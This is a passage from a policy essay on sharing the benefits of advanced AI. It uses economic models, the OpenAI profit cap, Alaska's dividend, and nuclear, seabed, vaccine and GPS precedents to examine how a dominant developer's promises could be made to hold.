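The second and third pillars can conflict. A country that learns to adapt a powerful model for its hospitals also learns to remove the model's safeguards. One response is to grade models by risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness for model weights. Under these tiers, a developer may share a model more widely if it has shown that this is safe, and restricts the model if there is a credible threat of misuse. A translation model could then be released to everyone, while a model that can break into computer networks would stay on its developer's servers.

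A companion brief to the Oxford framework, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), is more concrete. It proposes that India lead a public infrastructure programme for AI, modelled on its national payment system. India's supercomputing centres would host models in many languages, give partner countries computing credits, and train their officials and developers. The models would be small and cheap to run, and the brief cites Nigeria's open multilingual model, N-ATLAS, as an example. Countries could keep and adapt such models, which pose little danger because they are far from the frontier.

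For the stronger, proprietary models, the brief suggests borrowing from global health, where companies have pooled patents and varied their licence terms to get medicines to poorer countries. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patent pool lets other factories make the drug, while a cheap licence to use a model through an API leaves all the production with the developer. To make supply independent of the developer, as the pools did for medicines, the licence would have to include the weights or enough information to build the model.

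### Safer access and deeper dependence

The safety argument for managed access is strong. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and close an attacker's account. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Most people would lose little under managed access, since a nurse or a shopkeeper wants a model's answers and has no use for its weights. Dennis and colleagues write in their summary that sharing access may be relatively practical if there are careful rules against malicious use.

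Offering access can also encourage cooperation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer other countries monitored use of its most advanced private models to persuade them to join a coalition on safe AI development. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless access is part of the deal.

But whoever can cut off an attacker can also cut off a government that has fallen out of favour. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use benefit sharing to force weaker ones into policies against their interests. A developer that monitors for misuse can also see what a foreign ministry or a rival company is working on. And the better the service, the less reason a country has to train its own engineers or pay for its own computers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij,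 2025) stresses that the rivalry between the United States and China already shapes who gets the benefits of AI.

Both arguments can hold, because they apply best to different models. The safety case is strongest for a model that can do serious harm, while the worry about dependence is strongest for the everyday services that schools, clinics and tax offices need to keep running. ICT4Peace proposes helping countries adapt open models and share computing power within their regions, and it points to Apertus, a fully open model from Switzerland. A country could use a frontier developer's service for its hardest problems and keep an open model on its own computers for essential work. This is fairly practical now because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. If the gap widened, the country's open model would still keep its clinics running, but it would be little help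 against a developer that had turned hostile.

### A month without supply

A drafter can test any of these arrangements with one question: what could the recipient still do a month after supply stopped?

Suppose a hospital has to read 200 scans a day. Without AI, a radiologist can read 25 a day, so the hospital needs eight. With a developer's AI service, each radiologist can read 50, and the hospital cuts its staff to four. If the service stops, those four can read only 100 scans a day, and after 30 days the hospital has 3,000 unread scans. A second hospital with the same contract kept all eight radiologists and used the service to double-check their work, so it has no backlog. The harm from losing a service therefore depends partly on what the recipient gave up after the service arrived, and a drafter should reassess it every year.

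| What the developer shared | What the recipient can still do after a month |
|---|---|
| Free accounts or API credits | Keep old answers, and switch if another supplier is good enough |
| Time on general-purpose chips | Move its own models and data to other computers, if it can find and afford them |
| Early access for defenders | Keep the repairs it has made, but not check new software with that model |
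| The AlphaFold database | Use every structure it has downloaded |
| The AlphaFold 3 server | Use saved predictions, but make no new ones |
| Downloaded weights, such as AlphaFold 2's | Everything it could do before, if it has the computers |

If the supply stops, only the database and the downloaded weights remain almost fully usable. The database is also safer to share than the weights, because readers can't ask it new questions. A recipient whose work needs new answers every day needs a replacement ready before the supply stops. A hospital could keep an older open model on its own computers and switch to it for one day every few months to test whether staff can still work with it.

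## Making the promise hold once the developer is dominant

A hospital can keep a backup model in case its AI service stops, but people who live on a developer's payments have no such fallback. The developer may also find it easiest to stop paying just when it earns the most. Economists call this a commitment problem, because a promise is hard to believe if its maker will later be strong enough to break it with few consequences. Huang and Manning raised this objection to the windfall clause. The problem is much older than AI, and economists worked out its logic by studying how poor people got the vote.

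### Why elites shared votes and not just money

In the nineteenth century a small elite governed Britain, and it gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why it did not just pay the poor to keep quiet. Their answer is that the poor would have doubted that the payments would last. The model behind this answer has four parts:

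1. A rich elite sets the taxes. The poor majority can overthrow it, but only in years that favour an uprising, and an uprising destroys part of the country's wealth.
2. Such a year comes with probability q, whatever happened the year before.
3. In a dangerous year the elite can hand out money or extend the vote. It can stop the money later, but the model assumes that it cannot take back the vote.
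4. In a quiet year nobody can force the elite to pay, so it pays nothing.

Suppose the elite can pay each poor person at most $100 a year, and people value next year's money at 95% of this year's. With the vote, the poor can award themselves the $100 every year, worth $2,000 in total. If only 10% of years are dangerous, a promise of money is worth $290, with $100 paid now and $190 in expected later payments. A poor person who expects to gain $1,000 from a revolution would reject the promise but accept the vote. If 80% of years were dangerous, the promise would be worth $1,620, and the elite could buy peace without sharing power. The promise is worth $1,000 when q, the share of years that are dangerous, is about 47%.

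A constant threat makes promises more believable than an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its old elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

The British record fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said he wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also helped. Later research supports the general pattern. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to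 the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after mass protest.

Even the right to vote could be taken back. France gave it to all men in 1849, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

A developer asked to give up control in return for a guaranteed income could also doubt that it would be paid. The Royal Swedish Academy describes the same problem in political reform, where an elite has little reason to believe reformers who offer to compensate it for stepping down, because they need not pay once it has lost power.

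### What a developer saves by breaking its word

The developer's side of the problem fits into a short formula. Let π be its yearly profit, s the share it has promised to pay out, and δ the value it puts today on a dollar that arrives next year. If it stops paying for good, it saves sπ this year, δsπ next year, δ²sπ the year after, and so on. The total is

sπ / (1 − δ).

If the developer earns a profit of $1 trillion each period, has promised to share 10% of it and has a discount factor δ of 0.95, breaking the promise saves it $100 billion ÷ 0.05, or $2 trillion in present value. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise only if someone can make it lose more than $2 trillion for breaking it.

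| Yearly profit | Value of next year's dollar (δ) | Saved by breaking a 10% promise |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.90 | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.95 | $200 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.95 | $2 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0.98 | $5 trillion |

Dominance raises the saving by increasing profit and possibly also δ. δ may rise because a company with no serious rival can be more confident of next year's profit than a company that might be overtaken.

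The penalty can also grow with profit. If customers and staff left in protest and profit were 15% lower every year from then on, the $1 trillion developer would lose $3 trillion, so it would keep paying. A company with a hundredth of the profit would make the same choice, because its saving and loss would both be a hundred times smaller. As long as the penalty is a fixed fraction of profit, the promise holds if that fraction is larger than s.

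A dominant developer is dangerous because protest over a broken promise may cost it a smaller share of its profits. Customers who have no equally good model to move to will mostly stay, and staff have less leverage if AI does their work. If protest costs the developer only 3% of its $20 trillion in total profits, it loses $600 billion but saves $2 trillion by breaking the promise. A fine of $50 billion would hardly matter. The government could threaten to take over the company, but this would deter the developer only if it believed the chance of a takeover was above 10%. It may doubt that a government would seize a company whose models run the government's cyber defences.

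A smaller promise is easier to believe. If the developer promises 2% instead of 10%, it saves only $400 billion by stopping payment, and the 3% protest would be enough to keep it paying. Drafters who push for a very generous share will probably need stronger enforcement.

Executives don't care only about money, and some might keep an expensive promise because they believe in it. But their successors may not share their beliefs, so the formula is still a sensible test for a plan that has to outlast the people who signed it.

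### If governments stop needing people

A government could force the developer to pay, for example through a tax. But the public would then depend on the government to pass the money on, and two works from 2025 argue that AI would weaken the government's reasons to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to listen to its citizens less. They add that redistribution makes citizens who used to fund the state depend on it for their income, so the state gains leverage over them as they lose theirs. They still list taxes on AI revenue among the possible remedies, but they expect such measures to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

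In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument to companies. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that does everyone's job would remove the first reason, and AI surveillance and drones could remove much of the second. They compare the result to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

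The political scientists Eibl and Hertog offer a useful comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither had changed rulers since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays out of fear can stop when the fear passes, as also happens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the threat of revolt is low. Oman did keep paying for four decades, so a promise made under pressure can last a long time, but it might not survive a technology that made revolt hopeless.

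Neither work is a forecast with tested probabilities. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar collapse of democratic institutions but treats it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

### Courts, elections and Norway's oil fund

The main reply is that incentives are not everything. Courts can order a company or a ministry to pay, voters can remove a government that cuts their income, and officials may regard some money as untouchable. Norway is the usual example. It puts the state's oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 its main parties have agreed to spend only about the fund's expected return, now set at 3% a year. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so 3% comes to about $9,000 per person each year for public spending. The spending rule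 is a political agreement that no court enforces.

Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the curse through good government. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago also conceded that voters in healthy democracies could beat it. But both worry that few countries can copy Norway, which had been a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts for decades before it found oil. They also cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

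Some scholars doubt that the resource curse is a general rule. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* argues that its political effects may be limited to certain times and places. Australia, Canada and the United States also have large resource industries and have stayed democratic. In the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. That objection is fair, and it applies to any pair of countries, including Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

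Norway is weaker evidence for the AI case than it appears. Oil brings in about 30% of the state's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and businesses, so the state still needs them. Norwegians can also strike, and the state relies on them to serve in its army. Norway shows that good institutions can resist the temptation of easy money, but its institutions have never been tested in a state that no longer needs its people.

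Another objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks their feedback loops all run in one direction, although historically people who dislike a technology's effects have organised against it, sometimes before it arrives. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could alone cause major social conflict. This seems right, and it makes the gloomier scenarios less likely. For a sharing plan, though, the timing of protest matters most. In the voting model, protest raises q while people still have leverage. If they use that leverage to win a yearly payment that the payer can cancel, they may have nothing left to bargain with when the payer cancels it.

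### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

In 2019 OpenAI made a promise meant for the case of a dominant developer. It set up a business controlled by its nonprofit and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money (Fortune, 2024), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said at the time that it expected lower limits for later investors. It negotiated these one by one, and in 2021 Sam Altman said that the limit was down to "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

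The rules were also meant to protect the nonprofit's judgement. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI would move to ordinary shares. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate, but not in a field with many strong companies. OpenAI completed the change that October, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake.

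The exchange could leave the nonprofit better or worse off, depending on how much the business turns out to be worth. Suppose the capped claims of all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion (the real total is not public). If the business were worth exactly that, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the cap, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. The two arrangements would give the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion, and above that the cap would give it more.

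| Value of the business | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gained if OpenAI is moderately profitable, but gave up most of its claim if profits are extreme, which is the case the cap was designed for. It also received a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover part of what it gave up. Altman's argument about competition was reasonable in 2025, but the cap will not return automatically if OpenAI later pulls far ahead of its rivals.

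No court had to decide whether OpenAI could break its word, because everyone with a right to object agreed to the change, and the people who might have received the money had no say. The investors gained from the change. SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion investment, could have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The nonprofit's board consented. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control of the company, and let the restructuring go ahead.

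### Alaska's halved dividend

Alaska shows what can happen to a promise written into law. In 1976 a constitutional amendment created a state fund for part of the state's oil income and allowed the principal to be used only for investments. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution does not mention the dividend, whose size depended on a formula in an ordinary statute.

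In 2016, after a fall in oil prices, Alaska had a deficit of more than $3 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. It held that the legislature has to approve the spending each year, as it does for other programmes, and that the governor can veto it, so the dividend formula had never guaranteed the money.

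Alaska's voters objected, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to pay full dividends and make up for the earlier cuts. The legislature would not fund his promise. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, still well below what the formula would have paid.

Alaska's case is fairly encouraging in some respects. Walker was trying to close a deficit, not to enrich himself, and the money he withheld stayed in the fund. Alaskans have received something every year for more than four decades, and nobody has spent the principal. But the state cut the payment in half the first time it badly needed the money, even though the payment was popular, went directly to voters and had a clear legal formula. The principal, which the constitution protects, held up much better than the payment set by ordinary law.

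### The Cali Fund and the price of saying no

Companies that develop drugs, cosmetics and seeds often use genetic data from plants and microbes, much of it from poorer countries. In February 2025 the members of the UN biodiversity convention opened the Cali Fund so that these companies could share their gains. Its guideline is that the larger of these companies should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Supporters hoped the fund would raise up to $1 billion a year.

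The first contribution came about nine months later. It was $1,000, from a start-up called TierraViva AI.

A drug company with a yearly profit of $10 billion would owe $100 million a year under the guideline. At a δ of 0.95, it saves $2 billion by never paying. It loses almost nothing, because the databases are open to everyone and the fund cannot shut it out. The companies never promised to pay, and some may be waiting for governments to turn the guideline into law or may fear paying twice for the same data under national rules. The slow start is therefore weak evidence about companies' good faith but useful evidence about voluntary plans. Even a 1% share, which is tiny compared with what people ask of AI developers, raised almost nothing when companies could refuse without penalty.

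### Devices that bind

A drafter can make a breach more expensive or leave the developer with less to withhold. Five devices do one or both.

**Contracts that others can enforce.** The OpenAI cap was weak because so few parties had to agree to drop it. Even if it is legally binding, a windfall clause has a similar weakness when a single distributor signs for the public, since a distributor friendly to the company could release it in exchange for something smaller. A stronger contract would give several unrelated beneficiaries, such as charities in different countries, the right to sue and require all of them to approve any change. Contracts also fail if a company ignores them and the state won't seize its assets to enforce a judgment of, say, $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can close many loopholes, but they doubt that the clause could deal with a company that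 deliberately flouts it.

**Irrevocable transfers.** Once a developer has given something away to an independent holder, it saves nothing by changing its mind. Anthropic's fund does not yet meet this condition because Anthropic still owns it. Shares held independently can still lose value if the developer issues many new ones or moves its profits to another business. The developer cannot take back or devalue money that recipients have already spent.

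A developer could buy out its promise in advance, which is much cheaper to do early. Once it makes $1 trillion a year in profit, buying out a 10% promise would take $2 trillion, which no company could pay at once. If it has a 5% chance of reaching that profit in ten years, the promise is worth about $60 billion today (5% of $2 trillion, discounted for ten years). A young company would have to pay most of this in shares, which would bring back the risks of share transfers. It could instead leave a deposit that it forfeits if it stops paying. But even if the deposit covered three years' payments, or $300 billion at that profit, the developer would still gain $1.7 trillion by forfeiting it and ending the payments. Advance payment also fails if the estimate behind it is too low, because the recipients cannot claim more later.

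**Independent trustees.** Trustees can demand payment, refuse a bad exchange and take the company to court. They are more likely to resist pressure from the company if their only duty is to the recipients and the company has no part in choosing or removing them. OpenAI's voting rule for directors was a sensible precaution against financial conflicts, but it could not stop directors from honestly deciding that the cap no longer suited the company, and it is hard to see how any rule could. Trustees also depend on the company for information, and they can do little about a profit shift if they learn of it two years late.

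A statute binds developers that never promised anything, which would solve the Cali Fund's problem, and the state can enforce it from the start. But a later legislature can repeal it or leave the payment out of the budget, and a dominant developer could afford a lot of lobbying. A constitutional rule is harder to undo but also much harder to pass, and it binds only one country. Kulveit and colleagues' warning applies most strongly here, because a statute makes the public depend on the state's goodwill as well as the developer's profits.

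Each device usually gives some warning before it fails.

| Device | Early sign of failure | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contract | The company asks for small changes, as when OpenAI's cap began to rise | Every beneficiary has to approve any change |
| Irrevocable transfer | The giver still appoints the holder's managers, or issues many new shares | Outside managers, and extra shares for the holder when the company issues more |
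| Payment in advance | Profits run far ahead of the forecast behind the payment | A second payment if profits pass a set level |
| Independent trustees | Seats stay empty, or accounts arrive late | A court can fill vacancies and order the company to open its books |
| Statute | The legislature treats the payment as one budget item among many | Constitutional protection for the payments as well as the principal |

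Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue too. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies were rising towards the Saudi figure, a country would have reason to strengthen its citizens' legal claims quickly, while the government still needed its citizens' taxes.

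Most of these devices are also easier to obtain early, when a developer still needs investors, staff and permission to build. They differ in how much they depend on outsiders still having power later. Cash that people already have needs no further enforcement, while a contract needs a court backed by a government willing to act against the developer. A drafter should list everyone who is supposed to punish a breach and ask whether they could still do so if the developer switched off their AI. If the tax office, the police and the courts all run on the developer's models, a promise that depends on them is much weaker than its wording suggests.

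## Learning from cases where states shared a product and withheld the technology

Governments often make promises to each other that no court or police force can enforce. Some of these promises resemble benefit sharing in AI, with countries offering others the products of a powerful technology but keeping the technology itself. Nuclear energy provides two examples, and deep-sea mining, vaccines and satellite navigation provide one each. Five cases can't prove a rule, especially since people mostly remember the arrangements that caused disputes, but they give people drafting an AI agreement some idea of how recipients behave.

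### Nuclear explosions on request

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release trapped gas. The two countries carried out about 150 such experiments between 1957 and 1989, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. In the 1960s they were also negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Gilinsky (2024) writes in *More on nuclear treaties* that the countries without nuclear weapons worried about missing out on an important technology and insisted on a guarantee of access to its benefits.

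In Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons got a guarantee that the treaty's members would make any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to them "on a non-discriminatory basis". The charge for each device would be as low as possible and exclude research costs, much like an AI subscription sold for the cost of the computing.

The treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes, because an explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. A nuclear power would therefore have had to provide the explosion as a service, with international observers present.

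Mexico wrote the first draft of the article in 1967. That draft, in a telegram published by the National Security Archive, barred nuclear powers from withholding help because of "extraneous considerations", a phrase that is not in the final text. Mexico also wanted to give nuclear powers a "duty" to promote peaceful nuclear energy more generally. Washington and Moscow both refused but agreed to "facilitate" it, as Burr (2018) recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*.

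No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion. Delcoigne, in *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE*, lists three early enquiries to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would have arranged the service. Romania asked about oil wells, Czechoslovakia about gas, and Madagascar about a rock in the way of a new harbour. Four nuclear powers offered to send experts to Madagascar, but the project did not go ahead. In 1976 Egypt invited the agency to look at the Qattara Depression, a desert basin it hoped to flood with seawater to generate electricity, but it never requested the service. By then the agency had a special unit, a register of suppliers and an advisory group drawn from 39 countries. The group last met in 1977, according to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995).

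Nobody broke the promise to share peaceful nuclear explosions, but the explosions never proved useful, as the treaty's members acknowledged in 1985. The United States had also been unenthusiastic from the start. In 1967 its secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Japan's foreign minister that peaceful devices were no different from the explosives in weapons. In the NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000), the members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the 1996 test ban treaty, which will prohibit peaceful explosions too if it enters into force. Countries without nuclear weapons had therefore given up the right to build these devices in exchange for a service that never existed. A drafter who accepts a future product in exchange for giving up a technology should ask for a substitute in case the product turns out to be worthless.

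The offer did not satisfy the countries that most wanted the technology. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, partly because the treaty barred it from developing its own peaceful nuclear explosives, and did not join until 1998. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. But documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had wanted to keep the option of a bomb because of China and Pakistan, so a better excavation service was unlikely to have changed her mind.

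### Reactor fuel in place of enrichment plants

Article IV of the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) points out that the article neither specifically recognises a right to enrich uranium nor prohibits enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that splits most readily. Most reactors need uranium with a share below 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same kind of plant can produce both.

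The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to reduce the need for enrichment plants. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium there and can sell some at the market price to a country that has lost its supply and cannot find another. Countries with enrichment technology still restrict its export, as the United States and its European allies were already doing in the 1960s.

The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan took 13 years to fill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million in 2006, and governments added $100 million. The uranium arrived in two shipments, on October 17 and December 10, 2019, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* gives the total as 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor or refuel it three times.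 With refuelling every 18 months, the reserve would keep that reactor running for about four and a half years. The world has around 440 reactors, so the bank could not help much if a major supplier cut off several countries at once.

The bank is insurance for emergencies, so it hasn't failed just because no country is known to have drawn on it. But a country that needed it would still depend on others. A manufacturer has to turn the uranium into fuel rods before a reactor can use it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium in and out.

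The strongest objections came from the developing countries that the bank was supposed to help. Some early versions of the idea required recipients to give up enrichment. Reaching Critical Will (2008), which monitors disarmament talks, reported that developing countries were wary of depending on a "cartel" of nuclear suppliers. The following year, their delegates stalled the plan on the IAEA's board and said they would not support anything that endangered their right to produce their own fuel (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty*, 2009). Some countries had also hoped for low-cost fuel, but the plan did not offer it (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise*).

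Supporters then changed the text to state that buying from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel industry. The board approved this version in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A year earlier, eight countries had voted against a similar Russian reserve.

Horner's table of how each country voted both times, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, suggests that the new wording persuaded few opponents. None of the eight earlier opponents voted for the 2010 plan. Four abstained, three had left the board, and Pakistan was absent. The new wording may have led some opponents to abstain, but changes in the board's membership also helped reduce opposition.

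Because the fuel bank does not require its customers to give up enrichment, it gives them no new reason to stop. Brazil has continued to enrich uranium, and so did Iran after the vote. Iran's envoy called the bank "a new problem" (Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*), alluding to Iran's exclusion over doubts about its nuclear programme. The eligibility rules make sense for preventing the spread of weapons, but they exclude a country with good reason to expect its fuel supply to be cut off.

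The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up uranium enrichment altogether in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors that run on imported fuel. It also secured the right to reopen the agreement if the United States gives another country in the region better terms. A country that gives up building its own AI models in exchange for access could ask for a similar clause.

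### Seabed revenue without the mining technology

Rock nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals outside national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority grants the right to mine them.

The original convention offered poorer countries both benefits and capabilities. They would receive part of the revenue. Companies from richer countries would survey two sites of equal value and reserve one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the authority planned to set up. A company that wanted a contract also had to promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. Developing countries that planned to mine a reserved site could ask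 for the same.

The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on these terms, and the duty to transfer technology was one of their main objections. A second agreement in 1994 removed that duty. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they can't find any, the authority can only ask companies and governments to cooperate. The 1994 agreement kept the principle of sharing revenue but deleted the payment rates and left new ones to be set later. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not.

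Poorer countries have received no mining revenue, because nobody has begun commercial mining. Companies have paid fees that help run the authority, and they have trained several hundred people from developing countries. Even a working mine might not pay much. A mine that sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 5% royalty, the lowest rate in one of the original payment options, would raise $100 million a year, or about one cent per person worldwide.

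A few small countries have responded by working with a foreign company. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, and those subsidiaries hold rights to explore reserved sites. The two countries expect payments if mining starts, but the company has the engineers and the machines. In 2025 the company applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters under an American law, outside the authority's system. If it mines that way, the authority will have no practical way to collect a royalty. About 40 other countries have called for a ban or a pause on deep-sea mining, mainly for environmental reasons.

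States agreed on the money more easily than on the technology, perhaps because the money was so far off. A windfall clause appeals to a company for the same reason, but the distant payment is a weakness for everyone else.

### Vaccine doses and vaccine know-how

COVAX, an international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, offered countries doses but not the knowledge needed to make them. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI. They aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and 92 poorer countries could get theirs free or nearly free. The companies behind the two leading mRNA vaccines, Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech, did not share their knowledge of how to make them.

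Britain began vaccinating on December 8, 2020. COVAX's first shipment, 600,000 doses for Ghana, arrived 11 weeks later, on February 24, 2021. In March a wave of infections hit India, and its government held back exports from the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's most important early supplier. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, when it should already have delivered two billion. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had sent nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories and had prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones.

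The contrast between sharing doses and sharing know-how is less clear in India's case, because AstraZeneca, a company in a rich country, had shared its technology by licensing the Serum Institute to make its vaccine. This gave the world far more doses, but when they ran short, India served its own people first, as richer countries had done. Countries with neither a factory nor a contract near the front of the queue had to wait.

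In June 2021 the WHO announced a hub in South Africa that would teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to help. Scientists at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, used public information about Moderna's vaccine to make a small laboratory batch by February 2022. The hub has since shared its methods with manufacturers in about 15 countries, but by late 2025 it still had no approved vaccine.

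COVAX supplied nearly 2 billion doses and the hub supplied none. The comparison is unfair to the hub, which started later, had no help from the companies that knew most, and was partly meant for the next pandemic. But it shows how long it can take to turn a working recipe into an approved product. Manufacturers with the know-how also need customers. Aspen, another South African company, obtained a licence to package and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa, but by May 2022 it had received no orders.

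The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Under the agreement, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. If manufacturers made 11 billion vaccine doses in a year of a future pandemic, roughly as many as in 2021, and all of them took part, the WHO would have 2.2 billion, including at least 1.1 billion free. It would receive the doses as they were produced, instead of after rich countries had been supplied.

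The WHO Pandemic Agreement has softer terms for transferring technology than for sharing products, since a company has to agree to any transfer. The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until the WHO's members adopt an annex with the detailed sharing rules, and 60 countries then have to ratify it. Negotiators were due to present the annex in May 2026. The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left the WHO in January 2026.

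### A free signal and three other systems

In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Ronald Reagan responded by promising that civilian aircraft everywhere could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American military's new navigation satellites, for free. Anyone can build a GPS receiver, which calculates its position from the timing of the satellites' signals.

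The United States kept control of the GPS satellites, the more secure military signal and the ability to degrade the free civilian one. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver's position could be wrong by about 100 metres. After President Bill Clinton ended this practice, the error fell to 10–20 metres. The United States later decided to build new satellites without the feature, but its forces can still jam the civilian signal over a particular region.

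GPS users got more than the recipients in any of the other cases. Billions of phones, cars, ships and aircraft use the signal, and their owners have never paid the American government for it.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite American objections. The European Union approved its main development in March 2002, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without it Europe would become a vassal of the United States. The first services began in December 2016, nearly 15 years later, at a cost of roughly €10 billion. Europe had other motives, including jobs and contracts for its space industry, so fear of being cut off from GPS cannot explain the whole decision.

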